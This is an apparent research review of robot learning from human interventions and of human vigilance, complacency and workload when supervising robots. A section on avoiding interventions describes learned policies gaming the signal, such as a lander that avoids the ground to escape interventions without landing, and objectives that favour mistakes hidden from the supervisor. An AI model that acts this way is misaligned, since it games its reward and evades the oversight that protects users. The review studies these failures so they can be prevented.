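The researchers concluded that their version would not scale to more complex games. Later methods such as RLIF use interventions directly in training the policy. *UniIntervene++* replaces a Blocker trained once with a program that keeps learning when to step in. This cut human intervention to 0.77% on a real arm, compared with 54.03% for a method that relied on an operator.

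### Learning from when the supervisor steps in

A supervisor who intervenes shows what they would do now and that something was wrong just before. HG-DAgger uses only the supervisor's actions, while Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), which Spencer and colleagues published in 2020, uses both kinds of information. EIL treats the robot's actions in a short window before an intervention as bad, and actions that led to no intervention as good enough to imitate.

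This extracts more from each hour of supervision, but it relies on the supervisor reacting promptly. Suppose the arm starts dragging the sleeve off line and the supervisor takes over 20 steps later. If the window is five steps long, the software marks the last five steps as bad and the 15 before them as good, including the step where the error began. If the supervisor never takes over, all of them count as good. A longer window catches the start of the error but also marks good actions before it as bad. Zhu and colleagues tested EIL with windows of 5 and 30 steps. It performed poorly when they labelled everything in the longer window as bad, and they suggest that such a window mixes good and bad actions.

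RLIF uses reinforcement learning instead of imitation. The robot gets a reward of −1 for the step just before an intervention and 0 for every other step, so it learns to avoid whatever leads to interventions. Luo and colleagues reason that people find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. Their example is a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. The braking is a clear sign of trouble but a poor action to copy.

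RLIF is therefore more tolerant of wrong corrections. The robot doesn't have to imitate the pull that tightened the sleeve. However, it gets no signal that the pull was harmful, because the pull scores 0 like any step without an intervention. Late interventions should also do less damage in principle, because reinforcement learning passes a penalty back to earlier steps. With a typical discount of 1% per step, a movement that is certain to lead to an intervention 30 steps later still carries about three-quarters of the penalty. Luo and colleagues report that RLIF did two to three times better on average than the best DAgger variants, and that the gap was larger when the expert was worse at the task.

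If the supervisor is looking elsewhere and misses an intervention, a step that nearly scalds the user scores 0, the same as a step in which the arm holds the cup level. Luo and colleagues say their method requires the timing of interventions to track how badly the robot is acting. Most of their simulated supervisors meet that condition by design. One kind judges the robot's action against a reference measure of how good each action is, and intervenes with a probability of about 0.95 when the action falls short.

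Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, combine the two approaches. Their software assigns a value of +1 to the human's actions during a takeover and −1 to the robot's actions that the human overrode. It then spreads these values to the other steps based on what followed them. They describe actions that draw no intervention as compatible with what the human wants, and assume that human actions are optimal. A wrong correction therefore gets the highest value, and the robot also learns to copy it directly.

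A supervisor may be silent because the arm is doing well, because they are waiting to see whether it recovers, or because they never saw the problem. *MILE* (2025) criticizes earlier methods for using silence without modelling why the expert chose not to step in, and proposes such a model. The model is an improvement for supervisors who are watching and are either satisfied or undecided, but it doesn't fit those who never saw the problem, because they didn't choose to stay silent.

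### How much delay costs

Zhu and colleagues tested delay most directly. Their threshold rule depends on $\alpha$, the supervisor's tolerance for accumulated error. Since nobody can read $\alpha$ from a person's head, the researchers asked supervisors after each intervention how late they had been, on a four-point scale:

- **1:** the vehicle has made a minor mistake, such as a slight slowdown.
- **2:** the vehicle has made a serious mistake that will cause a crash within 10 steps, has slowed down a lot, or has missed a clear opportunity.
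- **3:** the run will end unless the supervisor acts immediately.
- **4:** the vehicle has already crashed, or the supervisor has taken over but cannot prevent the run from ending.

Level 4 was necessary because real supervisors sometimes took over too late. The scale is coarse because people are poor at estimating exact delays. Supervisors can also give the ratings after the whole session.

The method, Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), uses these ratings to estimate a cost for every action. The software compares two equally long stretches of behaviour, one that ended in an intervention and one that did not. If the supervisor was at least as tolerant during the first as during the second, the first must contain more error. Training then adjusts the estimated costs to fit these rankings. If the estimated costs of the actions add up to $x$ in one stretch and $y$ in the other, the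 probability that the first stretch is worse is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,y - x}}$$

With totals of 3 and 1, this probability is 88%. Finally, the software trains the policy to copy the supervisor during takeovers and to choose low-cost actions everywhere else. The robot can therefore learn to avoid an early drift even if no supervisor demonstrated how to correct it.

This rule improves on treating all silence as approval because it gives more weight to silence from an alert supervisor than from a distracted one. If a supervisor who reacts to minor mistakes lets a stretch pass, the software ranks it above any stretch that drew an intervention. If the supervisor reacts only to imminent crashes, the software can rank that stretch only against ones that went badly wrong.

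The researchers tested the method in three driving simulations with human supervisors. Highway is a four-lane road with traffic, Roundabout requires leaving at the second exit, and Intersection requires a left turn across traffic. To imitate growing trust, the researchers asked supervisors to tolerate larger errors as the policy improved. A run ended if the vehicle collided, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

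| Training method | Highway | Roundabout | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| EIL | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| LfDI | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.40 |

*Share of runs that terminated (lower is better).*

On Highway, the vehicle trained with EIL was the fastest, but it crashed or left the road every time. Zhu and colleagues blame EIL's assumption that no intervention means no problem, which made its estimates of danger too low. EIL did slightly better than HG-DAgger in the other two tests, so the Highway result does not show that EIL always fails with late supervisors. In Intersection, other vehicles sometimes got stuck and blocked the road, so even an expert could not always succeed.

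Two further Highway results bear on whether LfDI would work for a robot beside a person. When the researchers replaced the supervisors' own ratings with the level of delay they had asked for, terminations rose from 0.34 to 0.58. The method therefore depends on people knowing and admitting how late they were, and an employee who expects blame for a scald has a reason to report a level 4 delay as level 2. LfDI also learned from extra runs with no supervisor, in which every crash automatically counted as level 4. Without those runs, terminations rose to 0.50. Crashes in a simulator hurt no one, but a company can't collect the same data by letting an unsupervised arm spill tea on people. For a robot that touches people, 0.50 is therefore the more relevant figure, and it is still well below 0.85.

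LfDI assigns a cost of zero to everything the supervisor does while driving, so it corrects for lateness and leaves wrong corrections untouched.

The researchers isolated the effect of delay using Humanoid, a simulated walking figure that is too hard for people to control. A program acted as the supervisor and took over when the figure's actions departed too far from an expert policy's. When HG-DAgger trained on equal amounts of data with high, average or low delay, the termination figures were 6.69, 4.33 and 2.14. The paper gives no unit for these figures. They may be percentages, but they cannot be fractions of runs like the driving figures. Whatever the unit, high delay led to about three times as many terminations as low delay. The difference between high and average delay is less certain, because results varied by nearly 2 points either way within each condition.

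When trained on highly delayed Humanoid data, LfDI scored 3.99 and HG-DAgger scored 6.68 (lower is better). With prompt supervision, HG-DAgger scored 2.14. If the datasets are comparable, as the almost identical HG-DAgger results suggest, HG-DAgger performed better with prompt supervision than LfDI did with late supervision, even though LfDI is newer and was designed to handle delays.

Termination is a rough proxy for injury in all these tests. Drifting off an empty road counts the same as hitting another car, and a gentle collision counts the same as a violent one. A robot arm in a home can also injure someone without triggering termination, by pulling steadily on a trapped thumb and then finishing the task.

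### Avoiding interventions without doing the task

RLIF trains a robot to avoid interventions, on the assumption that a robot nobody stops is doing well. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) shows how this can fail. In one simulation, a supervisor stopped a lunar lander whenever it descended too fast near the ground. The lander trained with RLIF learned to avoid the ground, so it drew no interventions but did not land.

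The researchers argue that this happens because interventions only rule behaviour out. If the supervisor intervenes whenever the robot departs from the best action, only the best policy avoids intervention. But many policies avoid intervention if the supervisor reacts only to one specific danger, and most of them may be useless. The researchers also prove that no rule for choosing among the remaining policies is right for every task, so the robot needs another source of information.

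They take it from the policy the robot had before the interventions began. Their method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Big( -\phi(s_t,a_t) - \omega\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)\big] \Big)$$

$\phi$ is the probability that the supervisor intervenes, $\gamma$ discounts later steps, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the new policy's choices differ from those of the earlier policy $\pi_0$. $\omega$ weights that difference. For the home arm, the earlier policy would come from demonstrations of dressing, so an arm that hovered safely beside the chair would score badly because its behavior would differ from the demonstrations.

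The researchers tested both methods with simulated supervisors who were late, missed problems or raised false alarms.

| Simulated supervisor | RLIF success | RIFT success |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and accurate | 0.62–0.66 | 0.99 |
| 20 steps late | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| 32 steps late | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Misses each bad step with probability 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.99 |
| Misses each bad step with probability 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
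| False alarm in 80% of good attempts | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| False alarm in 99% of good attempts | 0.59 | 0.61 |

RLIF's results often varied by 0.2 either way between repeated runs, so only the large differences in its column are informative. But its near-total failure at a 32-step delay shows that passing penalties back to earlier steps does not fully protect against late interventions.

RIFT's results look very good for inattentive supervisors, but the simulated misses are unlike real ones. In the simulation, whether the supervisor misses a problem is random and independent at each step. If a hazard lasts 30 steps, a supervisor who misses each step with probability 0.9 misses the whole hazard only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰), which is better than many attentive people might manage. At 0.99 the figure is 74%, a much harder test, and RIFT still succeeded 95% of the time. But a person looking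 at a phone misses 30 steps in a row, and a person whose camera cannot show the user's thumb misses every snag there. Random misses reduce the average penalty for a bad action without removing it. If the supervisor never sees a certain hazard, there is no penalty, and the interventions cannot teach the robot to avoid it.

For the same reason, an objective that penalizes only interventions would favour mistakes made out of the supervisor's sight over mistakes in view. Road Runner provides a small example, with a program as the overseer.

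False alarms harm training differently. Every intervention in these tests was an emergency stop that ended the attempt, so a needless stop kept the robot from experiencing what came next. Unnecessary interventions may still teach caution if they follow a pattern, while random ones mostly waste data. When the simulated supervisor objected to descent speeds that even the expert used, RIFT learned to approach more slowly than either the expert or its own earlier policy, and sometimes circled back for a second attempt after failing to land.

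How software records an emergency stop also affects what the robot learns. Pronovost and colleagues found that if the software treats the stop as the natural end of the task, the robot learns to avoid stops above all else, even when they carry no penalty, because a stop cuts off any reward it could still have earned. In their test, the success rate collapsed as a result. They recommend recording the attempt as cut short, so that training still accounts for what would have followed.

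All the success rates in the table measure the finished policy acting without a supervisor, so they don't count accidents during training. The standard training run took 2.5 million steps, which at ten steps a second would be nearly three days of continuous supervision. On a physical robot, any hazard the supervisor missed in that time could hurt someone.

### Tests on physical robots

Pronovost and colleagues used simulated supervisors because it is hard to control exactly when a person intervenes, whereas a program can be set to intervene 32 steps late every time. Even *GAINS* (2026), a method for learning from inconsistent human signals, uses built-in expert programs to supply the corrective actions in its benchmark. Simulated supervisors can also make mistakes. The one that Peng and colleagues trained for their driving simulation reached its destination about 80% of the time and crashed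 in about 10% of runs, but it checked every action without lapses in attention.

Physical experiments have used real people, mostly in conditions where staying attentive was easy or an error was harmless. *HG-DAgger* trained a full-sized car to weave between simulated obstacles. One person, who could see the obstacles on a display, taught the car from an auxiliary steering wheel while a separate safety driver monitored the vehicle throughout, so a teacher who reacted late could spoil the data without endangering anyone. Peng and colleagues report that in the physical test of EIL, a small racing robot drove round a rectangular track. Luo and colleagues had a person supervise a robot arm with a 3D mouse on tasks such as insertion, which involve contact with objects rather than people.

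Peng and colleagues studied a situation closer to that of the home arm. They trained a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot from scratch, with no reward and no prior demonstrations, to move forward without collisions or to follow a person at a distance. The robots had to learn to stop if someone suddenly stepped into their path. They learned within 15 minutes, which suggests that an attentive person's corrections can quickly teach a robot basic safety around people. The experiment did not test corrections from an inattentive person, and it is much easier to stay attentive for 15 minutes beside a moving robot than for a full shift in front of two camera feeds.

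## Experiments on attention and workload in people who supervise machines

Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied how well people stay attentive over long watches, mostly with laboratory displays, aircraft and cars rather than robots. Their experiments help explain why a supervisor's miss rate might rise. A supervisor can miss a snagged sleeve because of underload, when nothing has gone wrong for two hours, or overload, when three other robot arms need help at the same time. These problems need opposite remedies, because two extra robots might keep a bored supervisor alert but would make a busy one miss more.

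### Long watches

Mackworth published the first major laboratory study of watchkeeping in 1948. In his clock test, people watched a pointer move round a dial in regular steps and reported the rare double steps. Their detection rate dropped clearly after the first half hour. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review this work and the 75 years of research that followed. A telephone call, a half-hour break or news of how they were doing could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to pay special attention had no effect.

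This decline in detecting rare signals is called the vigilance decrement. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* cites a drop of 15% in 30 minutes on one monotonous task. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* reports that the decrement typically appears within the first 20 to 35 minutes, with half of the decline occurring in the first 15. If the home arm's supervisor follows the same pattern, changing supervisors every two hours would be too late to prevent most of the loss.

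A detection rate alone can't show what has gone wrong, as Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) argue in *Beyond detection rate*. People may have become worse at telling a signal from a harmless event, or merely more reluctant to respond. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities with two measures, sensitivity ($d'$) and criterion ($c$):

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

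In the formula $d' = z(H) - z(F)$, $H$ is the share of real signals that a person reports, $F$ is the share of harmless events that they report by mistake, and $z$ converts each share into a position on the standard bell curve. Suppose a supervisor starts a shift by stopping the arm for 90% of snags and 10% of harmless wrinkles, which gives a $d'$ of 2.56. Later they stop it for only 70% of snags. If they now stop it for 2% of wrinkles, $d'$ is still about 2.56, so they can tell snags from wrinkles as well as before but have become more reluctant to act. If they still stop it for 10% of wrinkles, $d'$ has fallen to 1.81, so they have become worse at telling the two apart.

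Klein and Feltmate describe a 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues, who pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies. Sensitivity fell during the watch in the vast majority of conditions. The average effect size was 0.71, and averages for different kinds of task ranged from 0.38 to 0.91, excluding one kind with only one condition. See and colleagues calculated effect sizes by dividing each fall by the error term for change over time, which usually gives a larger number than dividing by the differences between people.

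Thomson and colleagues later questioned whether such falls in sensitivity are real. In most vigilance tasks, people raise almost no false alarms, so the false-alarm rate can barely fall. If people become more reluctant to respond, only their hit rate drops, which lowers their calculated sensitivity even if their true sensitivity hasn't changed. The researchers asked people to respond to the names of four-legged creatures, and showed some of them similar words, such as the names of creatures without four legs, to provoke more false alarms. The apparent loss of sensitivity disappeared when they compared responses to the targets with responses to these similar words.

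Other researchers reanalysed a large study with a method that allows for lapses, in which a person stops responding for a while, and found evidence of lapses in place of the earlier evidence of lost sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate think it would still be wrong to rule out lost sensitivity in every kind of watch. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call the decline one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology but say explaining it remains a central problem.

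The right remedy depends on why a supervisor fails to intervene. A reluctant supervisor should act sooner if an unnecessary stop has no bad consequences, but that doesn't help a supervisor whose mind has wandered. Lapses in attention would also make misses come in runs, whereas Pronovost and colleagues' simulated supervisors missed each step independently.

### Rare hazards

People miss things more often when those things are rare, even if they haven't been watching for long. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, tested it by showing drivers real dashboard-camera clips lasting a third of a second and asking whether each showed a hazard that needed an immediate response. Four online experiments had 16 participants each and a fifth had 32, and everyone completed one session with common hazards and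 one with rare hazards. Participants missed hazards about twice as often in the rare-hazard sessions.

Drivers miss even highly dangerous hazards more often when hazards are rare. *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* (Song and Wolfe, 2024) tested this by combining the same data with danger ratings from 48 other drivers. The table shows how much the miss rate rose, in percentage points, when hazards became rare.

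| Experiment | Clips with a hazard | Rise for the least dangerous quarter | Rise for the most dangerous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback after every answer | 50% or 4% | 32 | 12 |
| Feedback, with a chance to correct the answer | 50% or 4% | 37 | 6 |
| Feedback only after a miss | 50% or 4% | 25 | 4 |
| No feedback | 50% or 4% | 9 | 6 |
| Rarer hazards | 10% or 1% | 20 | 12 |

People missed fewer of the most dangerous hazards overall. But in the experiment with full feedback, they missed them at least twice as often at 4% prevalence as at 50%. That 12-point rise is the only one in the last column to remain statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests, so the evidence about the worst hazards is weaker than the paper's title suggests.

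Participants missed some hazards because they pressed "no hazard" out of habit. When they could correct their answers, the effect shrank most for the most dangerous clips. A supervisor who has to approve every planned movement of a robot arm could make the same mistake, and after several hundred good plans could easily approve a bad one before taking it in. A supervisor who only watches the arm has no such button to press.

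Hazards are probably rarer with a well-trained robot than in these experiments. A hazard in 1% of clips is far more common than the one catastrophic attempt in 100,000 observations that Saunders and colleagues saw from their trained Pong agent. But a supervisor usually sees a robot arm for much longer than a third of a second, so the miss rates for road clips can't be applied directly to robots.

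Supervisors can also miss a problem while looking at the screen. *Normal blindness* (Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe, 2022) reviews cases in which people look but fail to see something clearly visible, in tasks from driving to reading medical images. An eye tracker could therefore record the supervisor looking at the sleeve when they missed the snag.

### Trusting a machine that usually works

Automation complacency is reduced checking of a machine because it usually works. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* uses a stricter definition, which counts reduced checking as complacency only if the person monitors less than they should and this leads to a failure. The paper describes an experiment that varied the automation's reliability. People caught more of its failures when it was less reliable, but still fewer than people doing the task by hand. Both experts and novices become complacent.

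Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. A supervisor who only watches one robot arm may lose attention out of boredom, but one who also has to label attempts and answer messages has a reason to check the arm less. That choice is often sensible, because the arm is working properly.

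*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* reports a later experiment by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues on the first time an aid fails after working correctly many times. The aid either gave wrong advice, which tests whether people follow it uncritically, or gave no advice when it should have, which tests complacency. A robot that asks for help when it is unsure can fail in both ways. It might display, with high confidence, a plan to pull a trapped thumb through the cuff, or it might pull the thumb through without raising an alarm.

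*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* notes that operators of extremely reliable aviation systems, which fail once in ten million hours, tend to underestimate the chance of failure. No learning robot is that reliable. The experiment in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* found that mind wandering did not depend on the system's reliability.

In an industrial inspection experiment by Cymek and colleagues, people who searched for defects with a robot partner found fewer on average than people who worked alone. Billing, Fraboni and colleagues summarise the experiment in *Human factors and cognitive ergonomics in advanced industrial human-robot interaction* (2025) and treat the result as possible social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort when someone else shares the work. Someone supervising a robot arm at home could also put in less effort if they thought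 an automatic monitor was checking the sleeve too.

### How many robots one person can manage

Fan-out is the number of robots one person can manage at an acceptable standard. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) gives an early estimate by Olsen and Wood:

$$\text{fan-out} \approx \frac{t_{\text{alone}}}{t_{\text{attended}}}$$

Here $t_{\text{alone}}$ is how long a robot can work without attention, and $t_{\text{attended}}$ is how long it then needs a person. Suppose a home arm works alone for 240 seconds and then needs 40 seconds of help. The formula gives a fan-out of 6. If the arms took turns perfectly, one person could manage 7, because each would need 40 seconds of help out of every 280.

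In real use, several robots can need help at the same time. Suppose each of six arms needs help for a seventh of the time, independently of the others. When one needs help, the chance that at least one of the other five does too is $1-(6/7)^5$, or about 54%. With three arms, it is about 27%. These figures ignore any backlog, which would make overlap more likely. If the waiting robot is folding laundry, the overlap only delays the work, but if the waiting arm keeps pulling on the user's thumb, she gets hurt.

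For safety, $t_{\text{alone}}$ has to be the time a robot can be left alone before it might hurt someone, not before it gets stuck. A purely human-gated arm has no alarm to alert its supervisor, so one person can safely supervise only one such arm, however rarely it needs correcting.

In simulated search tasks, Olsen and Wood found that the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight robots, though they expected this number to depend heavily on the task. *Plan or not* (2014) reports a much lower fan-out, the number of robots one person can manage at once, for remote search and rescue. The estimate was 2.30 for a robot that could plan for itself and 1.66 for one that could not. If fan-out is the inverse of the share of time a robot demands, the planning robot took up about 43% of the person's time and the other about 60%. People also did significantly better on a second task, a set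 of puzzles, when the robot could plan.

A learning robot can also demand less of its supervisor by resetting its own task. In *Reverse to Advance*, Qiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had a robot alternate between a hard task, such as inserting a peg, and the easier reverse task of taking it out, so that each attempt usually set up the next. If that fails, the arm returns to its home position and waits for an operator to restore the scene. One person could probably look after several such arms because they are harmless while they wait, but a robot that is partway through putting a sleeve on someone has no equally safe place to wait.

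*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Participants watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours and had to report the colour of the one that vanished. Sixteen people saw swarms of 4 to 20 drones that changed by no more than two between clips, and 18 people saw swarms of 8 to 24 with larger changes. Small changes had little effect on accuracy. People were less accurate after the swarm grew by eight drones, and more accurate after it shrank by eight, than when they had already been watching a swarm of the new size.

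After a small reduction in swarm size, people reported feeling more burdened than if the swarm had been that size all along, although their accuracy didn't show this effect. Both results suggest that supervisors of home robot arms would find it easier to take over a colleague's robots one at a time than eight at once. But Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that software can do most monitoring of this kind, leaving people to deal with new problems. Their drones also followed fixed flocking rules, whereas a learning robot's policy keeps changing. Experiments in which one person supervises several learning robots are hard to find.

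A second task can hurt performance even when a person works with only one robot. Billing and colleagues describe an experiment by Pluchino and colleagues in which older workers assembled parts with a robot. When the workers also had to do arithmetic, they made more errors, took longer and reported more mental effort, but they did not rate their own performance any differently. A company that relies on supervisors to say when they are overloaded could therefore find out too late.

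Overload and long watches can also affect performance separately. In a 40-minute detection task reported in *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time*, people with a high task load had lower sensitivity than people with a low load. Sensitivity also fell over time, but it did not fall significantly faster under high load.

### Taking over after passive watching

Situation awareness is a person's understanding of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. A supervisor who has been controlling the robot arm knows that the user's left shoulder is stiff and that the cuff has turned inside out. A supervisor who has only been glancing at the screen has to work this out before they can help, and the arm keeps moving in the meantime. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. According to *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, it regularly appears among the causes of incidents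 and accidents but remains hard to quantify after decades of research.

In *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2019), pairs of operators supervised robots together. A restricted set of controls left one operator in each pair with little to do, and operators felt more out of the loop. When both could choose how to control the robots and what to work on, the underused operator had a much heavier workload but was more engaged. The median times suggest that the teams also finished faster.

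People are slow to take over partly because they don't expect to be needed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* compares response times from two experiments with road scenes. In both, a warning sounded just as a hazard appeared. People took an average of 0.28 seconds to respond when every trial contained a hazard, but 1.67 seconds when only half did. The experiments also differed in other ways, so the difference in hazard frequency may not explain the whole gap.

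A cup moving at 0.25 metres per second travels 7 centimetres during a 0.28-second response and about 42 centimetres during a 1.67-second response. If it started 40 centimetres from the user's face, the slower response would come too late even if the arm stopped instantly. A full takeover should take longer, because the supervisor also has to pick up the controls and decide where to move the arm. Neither response time comes from people who had spent an hour watching a robot.

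Remote supervisors also have to work with missing or outdated information. In a pilot study with 20 operators, *On Multi-Human Multi-Robot Remote Interaction* (2021) found that workload rose and performance fell as more information was lost. Operators gave about as many commands as before but waited significantly longer between them, a strategy also seen in earlier remote-control studies. Two operators stopped their sessions early, at information losses of 2 and 2.5 seconds. Waiting to see the effect of each command makes sense if the robot stands still in the meantime, but an arm pulling on a sleeve may do harm while the supervisor waits.

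### Attention spent on false alarms

Supervisors also spend attention on robots that don't need it. McPherson and colleagues express their model of this as a formula. For a robot with position and direction $x$, let $V_S(x)$ be how far the supervisor thinks it would stay from an obstacle if it did its best to avoid it. The supervisor steps in when

$$V_S(x) + w \le \mu$$

where $\mu$ is the safety margin they want and $w$ is random error. If they think the robot turns more slowly than it really does, they will rescue it when it could still have turned away by itself.

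The researchers recruited 12 people to supervise simulated vehicles. Each person drove a vehicle for one minute and then watched other vehicles approach an obstacle, choosing when to step in. Software used these choices to estimate the supervisor's idea of a safe position. The supervisor then watched teams of robots cross a screen with ten obstacles. A robot had a 20% chance of failing to detect an obstacle as it approached. The supervisor had to infer this failure from the robot's movement and remove the obstacle. Removing an obstacle lost half as many points as a crash.

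Supervisors made an average of 12.5 unnecessary interventions per trial when the robots turned only at the limit of what was truly safe, 7.3 when the robots turned where that supervisor would have wanted, and 4.7 when the robots treated every obstacle as twice its real size. The difference between 7.3 and 4.7 was not statistically significant. Treating obstacles as larger than they were therefore reduced false alarms at least as well as learning each supervisor's beliefs. The home arm could use the same method by steering a cup well clear of the user's face, though its path would be longer.

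The experiment provides little evidence about missed interventions, because the researchers excluded people who overestimated the robots' agility and so would step in too late. Someone supervising a robot arm at home could make the same mistake if they believe the arm can stop instantly. In some ways this is worse than a false alarm, because nothing reveals the mistaken belief until somebody gets hurt.

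### Laboratory tasks and working supervisors

None of these miss rates is a reliable estimate for someone supervising a home robot arm. Klein and Feltmate acknowledge that many vigilance experiments are somewhat unreal, partly because researchers redesign tasks to produce enough false alarms for their calculations. A supervisor watching a person get dressed has more reason to care, and more to look at, than a volunteer watching a dial. Vigilance also declines more in some people than in others, and *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering* lists stress, motivation and a tendency to mind-wander among the reasons.

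*Understanding Is Key*, a study of experienced signallers using a real automated system under normal conditions, reproduced only some of the laboratory findings on trust. The clearest difference between signallers who often intervened and those who rarely did was how well they understood the automation, rather than how reliable they thought it was. Those who understood it better were more content to leave it unmonitored, so training supervisors to understand a robot may not make them watch it more closely.

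Breaks sometimes help. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline in detection. In the 40-minute task, however, sensitivity in the ten minutes after a break was still lower than at the start. A robot could pause every five minutes to rest its supervisor, but it would have to do so between tasks and not, for example, while dressing the user.

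Feedback has mixed effects. In an 18-minute experiment reported in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, sensitivity fell by 1.09 standard deviations of the individual changes without feedback and by 0.40 with periodic feedback. Yet in Song and Wolfe's data, the low-prevalence effect was smallest when people received no feedback. This may be because periodic feedback keeps people engaged, while feedback after every clip also teaches them how rare hazards are.

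Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues tested a way to make hazards seem less rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), 102 students searched for a T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of ordinary trials. Adding 50 trials with feedback, many or all of which contained a T, helped people find significantly more Ts in the ordinary trials without causing more false alarms. But the benefit hardly extended to a different target. So inserting recorded snags into a supervisor's video feed might help them notice real snags, but probably not a tipping cup. The paper also lists remedies that failed in earlier work, including showing people which parts of a display they had not looked at.

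Intermittently returning control to the operator can prevent complacency. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes this benefit as well established and reproduces it in a computer model. Human-gated learning returns control automatically at first, because a poor policy needs frequent takeovers. Once takeovers become rare, the home arm could occasionally give the supervisor control of a sleeve it could have managed alone. That would keep the supervisor in practice, but each extra takeover would also be another chance for them to pull the sleeve tight.

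## Studies of how people correct robots, including robots that touch them

Keeping a supervisor alert protects the user only if the supervisor also makes helpful corrections. Someone who sees the snagged sleeve at once may still move the arm the wrong way. How often attentive people make such mistakes depends on what they are controlling, how they take over, and whether the robot is touching them.

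### When people step in, and whether it helps

In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people familiar with teleoperation supervised a simulated robot arm while it learned three tasks, such as picking up a can. They watched two camera views and could take over at any time with a 3D mouse. They controlled the arm for about 40,000 of the 200,000 recorded steps.

These people tended to wait before taking over, whereas simulated supervisors often react to a single bad action. Just before a takeover, the robot's progress had stalled or reversed, but its individual actions were about as good as at other times. The researchers had told participants to step in when the robot was failing or making too little progress, so the instructions may partly explain this pattern. Individual takeovers were still hard to predict. A model based on stalled progress picked out 61% of the moments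 when people intervened, but only 17.5% of the interventions it predicted were real.

Supervisors who wait for a robot to stall before correcting it are likely to miss some hazards, because a robot can hurt someone while its task is going well. For example, the home arm could injure a bent thumb by pulling a cardigan sleeve over it too quickly, without ever stalling. The study did not test whether people told to watch for injuries would behave differently.

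To judge the corrections, the researchers trained a separate reference policy for each task and used it to estimate the value of any action $a$ in any situation $s$:

$$Q^*(s,a) \propto \gamma^{\,n(s,a)}$$

Here $n(s,a)$ is the number of steps the robot still needs after that action if it acts as well as possible from then on. Because $\gamma$ is slightly less than 1, a faster finish has a higher value. If the person's action leaves 40 steps to go and the robot's would have left 50, the person's action is better.

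By this measure, the person's action was better than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant. After a typical human correction, the robot needed 3.16 times as many steps to finish as after the best possible action, compared with 1.91 times for human demonstrations. People therefore corrected less efficiently than they demonstrated, perhaps because a correction starts where the robot has already got stuck.

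The researchers also scored whole takeovers. If a takeover lasts $k$ steps and changes the number of steps remaining from $d_{\text{before}}$ to $d_{\text{after}}$, its score is roughly

$$\frac{d_{\text{before}} - d_{\text{after}}}{k}$$

A 20-step takeover that cuts the remaining steps from 60 to 50 scores 0.5. An expert would score about 1. In the study, 83% of takeovers scored lower than that, and 30.1% scored below zero, meaning the robot was further from finishing after the takeover than before it.

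All these scores measure time, so the 30.1% is not a rate of harmful interventions. For example, easing a sleeve back off a trapped thumb is the right thing to do, but it would score below zero because it makes dressing take longer, while dragging the sleeve through would score well. The scores also rely on a learned estimate of value, which may be wrong in unusual positions. The controls were easier than many real ones, since participants could move, open and close the gripper but not rotate it.

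### Taking over a humanoid robot

A humanoid robot is much harder to take over than a gripper. In *ROVE*, 50 numbers describe the robot's joints and fingers, and a person controls it by moving their own body. When the policy seems likely to fail, a supervisor pauses it. A second person, wearing a virtual-reality headset, then copies the robot's pose as closely as possible. If the robot is leaning forward with its fingers half closed round an eraser, the operator has to lean forward and half close their own fingers. The supervisor switches control to the operator only after the operator has copied the pose.

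Any remaining difference between the two poses becomes a movement at handover. If the operator's hand is 10 centimetres further forward than the robot's, the robot's hand may lunge 10 centimetres. The system filters the operator's commands to spread this change over time. *ROVE* cites work by Li and colleagues on such jumps, in which the robot also performed worse after the intervention.

Even skilled operators did not correct the robot well at first. Some hesitated or pulled the hand back, and others continued from a position close to failure while they got used to the robot. They could not feel what the robot was touching, and its joints had different limits from their own.

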